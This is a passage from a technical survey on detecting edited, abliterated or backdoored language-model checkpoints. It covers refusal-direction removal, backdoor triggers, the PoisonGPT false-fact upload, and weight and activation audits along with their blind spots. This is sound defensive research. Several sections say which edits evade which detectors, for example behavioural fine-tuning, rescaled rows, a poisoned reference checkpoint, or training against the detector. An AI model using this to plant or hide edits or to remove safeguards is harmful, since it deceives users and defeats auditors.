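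MEMIT also spreads the edit over several consecutive layers. With three layers, the first supplies a third of the required change, the second half of what remains, and the third the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer, because a change in one layer alters the keys in the next. The edited checkpoint differs from the original in several MLP output matrices, and the rank of each difference is at most the number of edited facts. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the question was reworded. Its score on facts about similar subjects, which should not have changed, fell from 83.5% to 73.7%.

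Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent that loss with a projection. They collect the keys of facts worth preserving in a matrix K₀ and build a matrix P that keeps only the part of a vector at right angles to all of them. That leftover space is the null space in the paper's title. Replacing a change Δ by ΔP gives

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

because PK₀ = 0. Weight orthogonalisation also uses a projection, but it multiplies W on the left and so restricts what the matrix can write. AlphaEdit multiplies the change on the right and restricts which inputs can bring it about.

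Suppose the edit in the example must preserve the output for (1, 1). Each row of the change must then be a multiple of (1, −1), and the edited matrix, ignoring a term that limits the size of the change, is [[0, 1], [3, −2]]. It sends (1, 0) to (0, 3) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. But (0, 1), which was not a listed key, now gives (1, −2) instead of (0, 1). The guarantee covers only the listed keys and their linear combinations.

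In real models that guarantee is approximate. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. No direction is completely unused, so they treat the nearly unused ones as the null space. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B, 98.9% of the new answers held, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT, but the score on similar subjects still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main scores and then tested larger numbers of edits. At 5,000 edits, success had dropped to about half in all four models, though GPT-J had largely recovered at 10,000, for reasons they could not establish. AlphaEdit did poorly on Gemma 2, and they suspect the cause is the normalisation of MLP outputs, which also stops weight orthogonalisation from being exact on that family. Llama-3 8B also became worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones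 that sound unsafe, with a sharp decline after about 5,000 edits. Rewriting thousands of facts may therefore weaken a model's refusals even when no one deliberately edits a refusal direction.

### What ordinary testing would reveal

Thousands of edits leave traces in standard benchmarks, but one edit probably doesn't. The difference in geometry matters most to an auditor when there is only one edit to find. If somebody has removed the refusal direction, almost any set of harmful requests will reveal it, as in the experiments by Arditi and colleagues. But a test of 1,000 facts chosen at random from a million has only one chance in a thousand of including a single changed fact. Detection depends on how many of the test prompts the edit affects, so removing a direction for some rare topic could be just as easy to miss.

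Testing nearby facts is of limited help to an auditor. On GPT-2 XL, ROME left accuracy on unrelated facts unchanged at 24.2%. Meng and colleagues call this an insensitive measure of damage, because an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects, so they tested those too. For instance, after an edit that moved Pierre Curie from physics to medicine, they checked what the model wrote about the physicist Robert Millikan, whose field stayed the same. Across 7,500 edits, each tested separately, the score on similar subjects fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. The average drop is real, but an auditor with one checkpoint and a few dozen questions could not tell it from noise.

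Even a question about the right subject can miss the edit:

- The wording may produce a different key. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compared edits made in different layers and found that success on reworded questions fell along with the similarity between the reworded key and the original.
- The question may run the other way. A ROME edit to what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it says when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark.
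- The question may be in another language. For edits made in English on Llama-3.1 8B, Verma and colleagues measured an α of at most about 0.4 on the German version of the key and below 0.08 on the Hindi and Urdu versions. With AlphaEdit, the model preferred the false answer in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German and 54% in Urdu.

An auditor can also look for these gaps. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that even the best editing methods often succeed through shortcuts, which show up when a tester negates the statement or asks the model to check it. A model that names the wrong city in one phrasing and the right one in another may have been edited. But unedited models also change their answers with the phrasing, so inconsistency is weak evidence by itself.

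Besides asking the model questions, auditors can examine its weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recovered planted answers from the edited weights alone in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that further training often weakens fact edits.

### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security gave an early demonstration of the risk. In *PoisonGPT*, they describe using ROME to make GPT-J-6B name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that released the original. When they tested both versions on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, accuracy differed by only 0.1%.

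Huynh and Hardouin concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits. Their own test gives this little support, because there is no reason to expect a toxicity benchmark to react to a changed fact about the moon landing. Results like those for ROME on unrelated facts are better evidence. Huynh and Hardouin were also promoting a tool for certifying where a model came from. Still, their edited file ran like any other copy of GPT-J, and a user who never asked about the moon landing would have had no reason to doubt it.

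The false name was the weaker part of the scheme because, as Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge, it relied on users mistyping the real one. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the planted falsehood. People downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, and Huynh thought most of them already knew about the edit. Anyone who doubted the file could have checked it without prompting the model, by subtracting the public GPT-J weights from the weights in the file.

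## Finding an edit by comparing a checkpoint with its original

An auditor can subtract the original's weights from the checkpoint's, and any nonzero result means the weights have changed. The auditor still has to work out what kind of change it was, because legitimate fine-tuning can also alter almost every weight. Some compiled edits are easier to identify because they leave a difference that ordinary training rarely produces.

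### The difference that full ablation leaves

Full ablation changes every writing matrix W by the rank-one matrix −r rᵀW, whose columns are all multiples of r. In the earlier example with r = (0.6, 0.8), the difference is

[[−0.36, −0.96], [−0.48, −1.28]]

Its columns are −0.6 r and −1.6 r, and its singular values are about 1.71 and 0.

An auditor can find this pattern without knowing r in advance. A singular value decomposition of each difference gives the output direction of its largest piece, up to a sign, and the auditor checks whether these directions agree from layer to layer. They are very unlikely to agree by chance. In a stream with 4,000 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, compared with 1 for identical directions.

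Once the auditor has r, the strength of the edit follows too. Multiplying a partial edit W' = W − a r rᵀW by rᵀ gives

rᵀW' = (1 − a) rᵀW

The row rᵀW' is therefore a scalar multiple of rᵀW, and the multiplier is 0 for full removal, 0.5 for half removal and 1.5 for amplification by half. Nothing in ordinary training keeps the two rows parallel.

A ROME edit changes only one matrix, so its output direction can't recur across matrices. If an editor removes a different direction at each layer, each edited matrix's difference from the original still has rank one, but the columns of these differences point in different directions from layer to layer.

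### Why ordinary training spreads the difference

Researchers measure how close a difference is to rank one by the share of its squared singular values that belongs to the largest:

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The denominator equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, so the share is the strongest piece's fraction of the total change. The share is 1 for full ablation and about 0.5 for removing two directions of equal strength.

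Ordinary training usually produces a change in the weight matrix W that is much less concentrated in a few directions than an edit. At each step, the optimiser changes W roughly by a sum of terms −η g tᵀ, one for each token in the batch, where t is the input to W, g measures how the model's error depends on W's output, and η is the step size. Each term has rank one, but g and t differ from token to token, and even a small fine-tune adds up millions of terms. Patterns shared by many tokens add up to a few strong directions, and the rest forms a long tail of weak ones.

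Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured how concentrated the weight changes from fine-tuning were in two small models. After fine-tuning on instructions, Wikipedia articles or code, the strongest direction accounted for between 3.8% and 9.6% of the sum of the squared singular values, averaged over the attention and MLP matrices, compared with about 0.5% for random noise. Even the most concentrated change, which came from training on text with its words in scrambled order, had a share of only 21%.

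Other measures of rank, though correct, would hide the contrast between a fine-tune and noise, because most of the singular values they count are in the tail. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that full fine-tuning on code produced weight differences with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, counting the directions needed to explain 90% of the variance. When Altaf counted the singular values that were at least 1% of the largest, an instruction fine-tune came to 97% of full rank and noise to 99.6%.

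The share is weak evidence of what a model learned. Altaf trained one model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and another on the same pairs with half the labels swapped, which left no consistent preference to learn. The share was 5.8% for the first model and 5.7% for the second.

Merged LoRA adapters are an exception to the rule that training spreads the difference across many directions. If B has one column, the difference BA has rank one and the share is 1; with eight columns, the share is at least one eighth. But each matrix has its own B, so the output directions can differ across layers. A direction that recurs in every writing matrix is therefore better evidence of a compiled edit than a high share alone.

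### WeightWatch

The strongest directions can also help an auditor identify which behaviour a change affects. In WeightWatch, the method of *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan decompose the differences in every layer's attention-output and MLP-output matrices and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each. They then run the fine-tuned model on a large sample of ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine between each direction and any token's activation. They flag a later prompt if its cosine with any direction falls outside that direction's range.

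False alarms become rarer as the sample grows. If n ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the limit is 0.26% after a million prompts.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with a backdoor, in which a secret phrase called the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of answers to prompts that contained the trigger, with false-positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, they think because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations. In three models that developers had trained to forget a topic, WeightWatch flagged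 36% to 95% of exchanges about that topic.

The directions come from the weights, so the auditor needs no example of the trigger to compute them. In one poisoned model, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. A standard statistical analysis of the activations failed to separate the two groups when only 10 prompts contained the trigger.

To try the method as a general audit, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had a language model describe the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, about 5% of the descriptions mentioned refusals. Emoji were mentioned in 26 of Qwen's descriptions and in one or two for each of the other models. Qwen did use emoji more often than Llama when tested on 50 suitable prompts, including them in half of its answers,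 compared with 6% for Llama.

This kind of audit can only find behaviour that occurs in the sample. If no sampled conversation contains the trigger, the audit will miss the backdoor, even if the direction behind it is on the auditor's list.

The method has to change for ablation, because full ablation leaves the edited model's residual stream with no component along r on any prompt, and a monitor on that direction would always record zero. The original model still has the component, so an auditor can take r from the weight difference, run the original on varied prompts, and read the prompts with the largest components along r. If the checkpoint is abliterated, most of these should be requests that the original refuses.

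### Combining weights and activations

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) presents an audit specifically for missing refusals. The audit compares a candidate checkpoint C with a trusted reference B and computes one signal from their activations and another from their weights.

The activation signal starts from 500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on matching topics. For each layer ℓ of the reference model, Hurtado computes a refusal direction r_ℓ as a difference of averages. The gap of either model M is then

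gap(M) = average over ℓ of r_ℓᵀ(h_ℓ − b_ℓ)

where h_ℓ and b_ℓ are M's average activations on the harmful and the harmless prompts, and ℓ runs over a band of middle layers. The signal is the ratio

ρ = gap(C) / gap(B)

which is 1 for an unchanged model and falls towards 0 as the refusal component disappears. Suppose there is one layer, with r = (0.6, 0.8), and the averages differ by (3, 4) in the reference and by (1.4, 0.2) in the candidate. The gaps are 5 and 1, so ρ is 0.2.

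The weight signal, called the weight energy, is the share of squared singular values from before, averaged over the attention-output and MLP-output matrices of the same layers:

E₁ = average of σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

To put the two signals on one scale, Hurtado subtracts from each its average over a reference set of checkpoints and divides by its standard deviation. Writing z for this operation, the combined score is

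s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

Hurtado listed 273 public checkpoints from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including Qwen models trained on outputs from DeepSeek models. A single workstation could fully process 71 of them. A classifier labelled 57 of these as uncensored based on their answers to harmful prompts, and Hurtado excluded the other 14, which still refused. The comparison group was 37 benign checkpoints: 26 fine-tunes, nine merges and two instruction-tuned models.

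| Score | AUROC | Detection rate, held-out families | False-positive rate, held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap ρ | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weight energy E₁ | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen uncensored checkpoint gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would give 0.5. For the other two columns, Hurtado left out one model family at a time, set the threshold on the others and applied it to the family left out. This is the fairer test, because an auditor will often check models from a family that wasn't used to set the threshold.

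The combination works better because the two signals miss different checkpoints. ρ relies on one direction per layer, so it can stay high when an editor has removed refusal along several directions. It also misses some reasoning models, which appear to decide whether to refuse while they write out their reasoning, after the audit has recorded activations. Those edits still change the weights along only a few directions, so E₁ detects them. With one threshold for all families, the combined score missed four of the 57 uncensored checkpoints and wrongly flagged five of the 37 benign ones.

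The samples are small, so the 95% interval for the held-out false-positive rate is wide, from 3% to 22%. The benign group also lacked quantised copies and models with deliberately strengthened refusals, and including either could raise the error rate.

Hurtado's weight energies are also hard to reconcile with Altaf's measurements. In Hurtado's benign group, 22% of the checkpoints had an E₁ of at least 0.5, far above the values Altaf usually found after full fine-tuning. Merged adapters may explain part of this, but Hurtado also reports high energy in six full fine-tunes of Qwen. The two studies used different models and training settings, and a threshold for E₁ that suits one collection may not suit another.

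### Removing refusal and reinforcing it

Weight energy doesn't show whether an edit removes refusal or strengthens it. The edits −a r rᵀW and +a r rᵀW have the same energy because changing the sign of a matrix doesn't change its singular values.

Hurtado checked this on an abliterated model further trained to refuse at length. The model refused every harmful test prompt, yet its E₁ was 1.0. Some of that energy may be left over from the abliteration, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the algebra. Checking whether the strongest output direction matches the refusal direction doesn't help either, because reinforcement acts along that direction too.

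A high energy E₁ is evidence that somebody edited the weights, but it doesn't show that refusal has changed. Evidence about refusal comes from ρ. When Hurtado removed a direction at right angles to the refusal direction, E₁ was again 1.0, but the model kept refusing and ρ stayed at 0.99. Removing the refusal direction itself brought ρ to about 0, and the classifier then judged 75% of the answers unsafe.

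For a compiled edit, the factor between rᵀW' and rᵀW would also distinguish removal (below 1) from amplification (above 1). Training that reinforces refusal does not necessarily scale rᵀW by a single factor. Hurtado tried a score based on how much of rᵀW the candidate had lost, extended to several refusal directions. Its balanced accuracy on held-out families was 82%, compared with 89% for the combined score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign checkpoints that pass.

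### Language models that read weight changes

Fitted scores like these don't show what a change does. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a summary of the weight difference and had it describe what had changed. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, to write code that makes web requests. Some versions had a backdoor that made the code send its request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test" when a task mentioned a certain project name.

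A script condensed each weight difference into one page with two tables. One lists the tokens closest to the strongest output directions. The other shows how the last MLP changed. To produce it, the script fed a token's embedding to the old and new versions of that MLP, subtracted the outputs and scored the result against the whole vocabulary, much as the model scores its final residual stream. In one backdoored model, a row in this table showed that the change raised the score of "invalid" at the token "test". This happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes.

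GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read each page together with a short brief on what the fine-tune was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and described the change correctly every time. It also flagged seven of 320 clean models (2.2%). It flagged none of the 47 after Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, and only one when the brief allowed the redirect.

Bulut designed the page around this particular backdoor, and results on other backdoors were worse. GPT-6 Astra missed all 12 models in which the backdoor changed one character of the address, and it caught two of 16 with harmful rules that another language model had proposed. It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which changed only attention matrices and so left the table about the last MLP empty. In a small trial on a one-billion-parameter model, it flagged all nine backdoored versions and none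 of 27 clean ones.

It is unclear how much the language model added. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, though it raised 26 false alarms on the 320 clean models. Over a wider set of tests, their difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

Running the models worked better than reading their weights. Bulut ran each fine-tune and its base model on six example tasks without any trigger and listed the tokens that the fine-tune made more likely. Using these lists, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. An auditor who has both checkpoints should therefore compare their outputs as well as their weights.

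Bulut's page can show what a backdoor does but not what triggers it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that can often identify the trigger. It measures how the weight difference affects each token, compares this with the effect in clean fine-tunes, and ranks the vocabulary by the result. In the model used for most of the experiments, the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was often part of the trigger.

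An owner can defeat a detector by training the checkpoint against it. Hurtado and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* both showed this for their own methods.

### When the reference is wrong

Every comparison so far assumes that the auditor subtracts the right weights. Subtracting the wrong ones by mistake may do little harm. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with its pretrained base model instead of the unedited chat model. The weight energy fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for the audit to detect the edit.

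Mistakes about which checkpoint is the original can be much larger, even with official releases. Altaf flattened each weight matrix into a vector and computed the cosine similarity between supposed parents and children. It was 0.99 or more for seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. For the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B and its published base model, it was 0.00, as if the two were unrelated. A checkpoint on a side branch had a similarity of 0.995 with the fine-tuned version and is almost certainly its real parent.

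The difference from the unrelated base still looked like the result of fine-tuning. Its singular values were about as concentrated as those of the difference from the likely parent, so an auditor who started with them would not have noticed that the base was wrong. Checking the cosine first would catch this mistake. However, a low cosine does not rule out descent, because Altaf found values between 0.20 and 0.60 for specialist models with long additional training.

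A high cosine doesn't show that the reference is unedited, either, because an abliterated model can easily have a cosine near 1 with the original. If the component of W along r accounts for 1/4,000 of the sum of W's squared entries, the cosine between W and the matrix with r removed is √(1 − 1/4,000), or about 0.9999.

An uploader might name an abliterated model as the parent of another abliterated checkpoint. If both lack the component along the same direction r, the removal cancels in the subtraction, and ρ compares one weakened refusal mechanism with another. Hurtado tested two checkpoints against references of this kind, and the audit missed the edit in both. Auditors can avoid this by getting the reference from its publisher, with a signed hash.

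### Hashes and signatures

A file hash is a short number computed from every byte of a file. With a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash, so a match shows that a download is identical to the file whose hash the publisher announced. A mismatch shows that the files differ, but not whether every weight has changed or only one character in the file's header. The announced hash must come from a trustworthy source, since anyone who replaces a file can post a new hash beside it.

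A digital signature addresses that problem by tying the hashes to an identity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published a signing format for models that works with several kinds of key and certificate. The publisher signs a list containing the hash of every file in the release. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its own catalogue this way, and IBM offers signatures for its Granite models as an experimental feature.

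To verify a signature with the software that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduced, a user supplies the files and the identity of the signer they expect. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) explains that users must first decide whether they trust an identity, and that a validly signed claim can still be false. Verification is still a manual step when a server downloads a model, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

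OpenSSF has proposed that model hubs sign every upload with the uploader's account and display a "signed" status. Under that scheme, the PoisonGPT file could have carried a valid signature from the account EleuterAI. The signature would have correctly identified the uploader, but it would not have shown whether the file's weights had been edited or which model it was derived from. OpenSSF still plans to add details to the format, including model version and training-data sources.

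In a weight comparison, the signature that matters is the original publisher's signature on the reference checkpoint. An auditor with a trusted original can subtract it from the checkpoint under audit and inspect the difference, so Google (2025) is too pessimistic in this case when it argues for signing on the grounds that a model is an "uninspectable collection of weights". A signature is a good way to obtain a trusted original, but it cannot show that the publisher's own weights are free of hidden behaviour.

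### Lineage tests

When a derivative's parent is not listed, an auditor can look for it with a statistical test. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that fine-tuning usually changes a model only to a limited extent, so its test measures how often a suspect model gives the same outputs as its possible parent. Because unrelated models also sometimes agree, the test compares the suspect with several unrelated models too, and checks whether its agreement with the possible parent is significantly higher. The test needs only query access to the suspect.

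*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the original's training data instead. Examples from late in training leave stronger traces than early ones. If a suspect model's behaviour correlates with that order, the model is unlikely to be independent of the original training run. The test requires a record of the order, which the developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

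Both tests can provide evidence that one model descends from another. An abliterated model should pass because it does descend from the original, and the lighter the edit, the more closely their outputs will agree. The tests can help an auditor choose which model to subtract, but they cannot show that the chosen model is itself unedited.

### Quantised copies

Many people run a quantised copy rather than the full-precision file that the publisher signed. Quantisation changes the stored numbers, so the copy's hash cannot match the signed one. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that signing the copy as well would identify who made it but would not rule out an edit, because that person could just as validly sign an altered copy.

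A stronger check is to quantise the signed weights again and see whether the result has the same hash. This works only if the auditor can repeat every detail of the original quantisation. The quantiser divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice, and this small difference can change the selected scale and therefore the bytes in the file.

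Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. None recorded all the information needed for an exact rebuild, partly because the format has no field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild 4-bit files from four repositories, and could not reproduce any of them from the published details alone. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each matrix, seven of eight files matched exactly on one type of processor. Exact checking is therefore feasible, but publishers would have to disclose more than they do now.

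Without a rebuild, the auditor can convert the quantised weights back to ordinary numbers and subtract the reference. The result is the edit plus rounding errors, and the share of squared singular values then becomes misleading. Take a square matrix with n rows and columns, weights of typical size w and independent rounding errors of typical size s. If r is a typical direction, ablation contributes about n w² to the sum of squared entries and the errors contribute n² s², so the share is roughly

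1 / (1 + n s² / w²)

For n = 4,000 and errors a tenth the size of the weights, this is about 2.4%, lower than the shares Altaf measured for ordinary fine-tuning. But the edit is still visible, because its singular value is about w√n, five times the largest singular value of the errors, which is about 2s√n. An auditor comparing a quantised copy should therefore look for one singular value much larger than the rest, and check whether its output direction recurs across layers.

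## Finding an edit without the original model

An auditor sometimes can't subtract the original model's weights from the released ones, because the uploader didn't name the original or because it is private. An edit can still leave traces in the released model's weights and activations, but most of these are weaker evidence than a weight difference.

### A direction that no matrix can write

The trace that full ablation leaves follows directly from the algebra. Multiplying an orthogonalised matrix by rᵀ gives

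rᵀW' = rᵀW − (rᵀr) rᵀW = 0

because r is a unit vector. Whatever input W' receives, it writes nothing along r. In the earlier example, r was (0.6, 0.8) and W' was [[0.64, −0.96], [−0.48, 0.72]]. The first column gives 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, and the second gives −0.576 + 0.576 = 0. The singular values of W' are about 1.44 and 0, and the output direction that belongs to the 0 is r, up to a sign. So the auditor can recover r from the edited matrix alone.

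A near-zero singular value in one matrix is weak evidence of an edit, because unedited matrices often have one too. In a random square matrix with 4,000 rows, the smallest singular value is roughly 1/8,000 of the largest. An unedited model is much less likely to have the same null direction in every writing matrix. Arditi and colleagues orthogonalise all of these matrices, so a fully ablated model should have this shared null direction. An auditor could decompose each writing matrix, keep the output directions with the smallest singular values, and check whether any of them recurs across layers.

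A more sensitive version scales the matrices to a common size and places them side by side:

[W₁' W₂' … W_N']

Multiplying this wide matrix by rᵀ gives zero in every block, so the matrix has a zero singular value whose output direction is r. If the blocks were 64 random square matrices with 4,000 rows, all the singular values of an unedited model's wide matrix would lie within about 13% of their typical size, and a zero would be obvious. Trained matrices produce larger outputs along some directions than others, so a zero would stand out less clearly in practice.

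This test has been derived mathematically, but its error rate on real checkpoints is unknown. In the closest experiment, *Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked individual matrices for near-zero singular values in 23 abliterated and 21 benign public checkpoints. The check had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and wrongly flagged 17 of the benign models. This is roughly the result to expect if unedited matrices often have tiny singular values. The check didn't test whether the direction was the same in every matrix, which should provide most of the evidence.

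### Missing and misleading signs

A partial edit shrinks the component along r but doesn't make it zero. Without the original model, an auditor can't tell whether the component was shrunk, amplified, or always that size.

If an editor changed only some layers, the edited matrices still have a zero singular value but the wide matrix does not, so comparing directions matrix by matrix is also useful. Four of the 23 abliterated checkpoints that Huang and colleagues collected had edits to only one kind of writing matrix. If the editor removed a different direction at each layer, no direction recurs across layers. Some tools also rescale the rows of a matrix after the edit. If D is the diagonal matrix of scaling factors, the null direction of DW' is D⁻¹r, which points along r only in special cases and can differ between matrices.

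Rounding also makes the zero inexact. If E is the matrix of rounding errors, the stored matrix is W' + E, and multiplying it by rᵀ leaves rᵀE because rᵀW' = 0. If the errors are a tenth the size of the weights, as they might be in a 4-bit copy, the component along r is about a tenth of a typical one. In a single random square matrix with 4,000 rows, roughly 250 other directions would have smaller singular values than that, so r would not stand out, though it still would in the wide matrix.

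Other matrices lack full rank even without editing. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's output matrix might have 768 inputs and write to a stream with 2,048 entries. Its rank is then at most 768, so there are at least 1,280 directions it can't write along. Only a direction missing from all the experts and all the attention matrices would be suspicious.

Even a shared null direction can come from a harmless edit. Some models use a normalisation that subtracts the average entry of the stream before each part reads it. This removes the direction in which all entries are equal, so someone can also remove that direction from every writing matrix without changing the model's answers, apart from rounding. The checkpoint would then fail the test even though its refusals were unchanged.

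After finding r, the auditor needs to learn what it did in the original model. Ordinary prompts won't help, because the edited model never has a component along r. But the edit doesn't change most of the matrices that read the stream, so the auditor can add the component back with a hook, as in activation addition, and watch what changes. If r was the refusal direction, the model will probably start refusing requests, perhaps even harmless ones. This is also an inference from the algebra and from what activation addition does in unedited models.

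### Messenger's scanner

A test based on activations doesn't depend on how someone changed the weights. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) starts from the observation that activations for harmful and harmless requests are usually well separated in safety-trained models. If they aren't well separated in a checkpoint, someone may have altered its safety training, or the checkpoint may never have had any.

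The scanner runs 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests the model should refuse. The prompts in a pair are alike on the surface, such as a request to build a bomb and one to build a birdhouse. For each concept, the scanner takes the difference of the two average activations as a direction and measures how far apart the groups lie along it:

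separation = (mean component, harmful − mean component, harmless) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of the spread within the groups. If harmful prompts average 6, harmless ones average 2 and s is 0.8, the separation is 5. A model passes above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2. The scan takes less than a minute per model on a data-centre GPU.

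The scanner needs no reference model because it computes the direction from the checkpoint under test. For the same reason, it measures whether the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A model can do this perfectly well and still answer both.

Messenger tried the scanner on 14 models with one to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were ordinary instruction-tuned models, two were base models, two were abliterated, and three were uncensored fine-tunes. To test the thresholds, Messenger left out each model in turn, recomputed the thresholds from the other 13, and used them to classify the one left out. The classification matched the model's category in 10 of 14 cases.

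Two of the four mismatches arguably support the scanner. It rated Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, an official release, as critical with a separation of 1.39, and the model complied with 95% of a set of harmful requests. It also rated an abliterated Llama 3.1 8B as critical where the model's category called for a warning, and that model complied with 93%. The other two were clear misses.

Across the 14 models, separation on harmful content had a correlation of −0.546 with compliance, so models with less separation tended to comply more. Separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The correlation is barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), and the rank correlation is not significant (−0.423, p = 0.13). The compliance scores are also rough, because they come from 20 requests per model and a search for refusal phrases near the start of each answer. By this measure, the unmodified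 Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already complied with 57% of requests.

Sixteen pairs of prompts are also too few for a firm verdict. When Messenger resampled the pairs, the 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4, about as large as the pass mark. Six of the seven instruction-tuned models passed, but only two would pass if judged by the lower end of the interval, which Messenger recommends as the more honest figure. The measure holds up well under quantisation. Storing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 4 bits lowered its separation only from 5.67 to 5.42.

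Hurtado ran the scanner on the larger collection used to test the two-signal audit. On held-out families, it detected 35% of the uncensored checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6% of the benign ones. The 71% result on 14 models was therefore probably an overestimate. A pass from this scanner is weak evidence that a checkpoint is intact.

### Four classes of modification

Messenger sorts changes to safety training into four classes by what they do to the activations:

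| Class | Example | Separation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training removed or never present | Dolphin 2.9, based on Llama 3 8B | 1.32 | 95% |
| Orthogonalisation, with collapse | Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 | 93% |
| Rotation without collapse | Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 | 100% |
| Behavioural fine-tuning | DarkIdol 1.2, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | 97% |

The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a separation of 5.67 and the unmodified Gemma 2 9B has one of 4.66, so the last two models in the table look nearly normal. Messenger checked whether they would look abnormal at another layer. DarkIdol's separation stayed at or above 4.01 at every layer tested, and the abliterated Gemma model's separation was almost identical to its parent's across layers.

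For such cases the scanner has a second mode, which compares the checkpoint with a stored fingerprint of the model it is supposed to be. The fingerprint consists of the three directions and takes up about 50 kilobytes. The auditor doesn't need the original weights, but someone must have already scanned a trustworthy copy. A checkpoint fails if the cosine between its direction and the stored one is below 0.8, or if its separation has changed by more than 20%. The abliterated Llama model fails both tests, with a cosine of 0.55 and a 41% change in separation.

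DarkIdol passes the scan in both modes. Messenger does not identify how DarkIdol's maker trained it, but suggests that the training may have changed how the model turns its activations into words and left the middle layers alone. Whatever the explanation, the scanner can't detect this class, which can be identified only from the model's answers.

Messenger reports that the second mode catches the Gemma model, but the published numbers don't support this. At the layer the scanner selects, the cosine is 0.83 and the separation falls about 15%, from 4.70 to 4.01. Both changes are within the stated limits, as is the cosine averaged over layers, 0.84. The cosine drops to 0.70 at some layers, so a rule that failed any model with a single layer below 0.8 would catch this one, but Messenger doesn't report how many honest fine-tunes would also fail. As written, the scanner misses two of the four classes.

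The classes are based on very few models, and the last three have only one example each. Messenger attributes the difference between the two abliterated models to different procedures, because the person who made the Gemma version reported that orthogonalisation alone didn't work as expected. That is consistent with the algebra, since Gemma 2 normalises what each part writes. But when Huang and colleagues compared this same checkpoint with its original, about 99% of the weight change lay along one direction per matrix, as it would after ordinary orthogonalisation. The figure was about 1% for the Llama model, which Messenger treats as the textbook case, apparently because its maker had rescaled the rows. "Rotation without collapse" may therefore reflect how Gemma processes an edit more than what the editor did to the weights.

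### Recognising an edited fact

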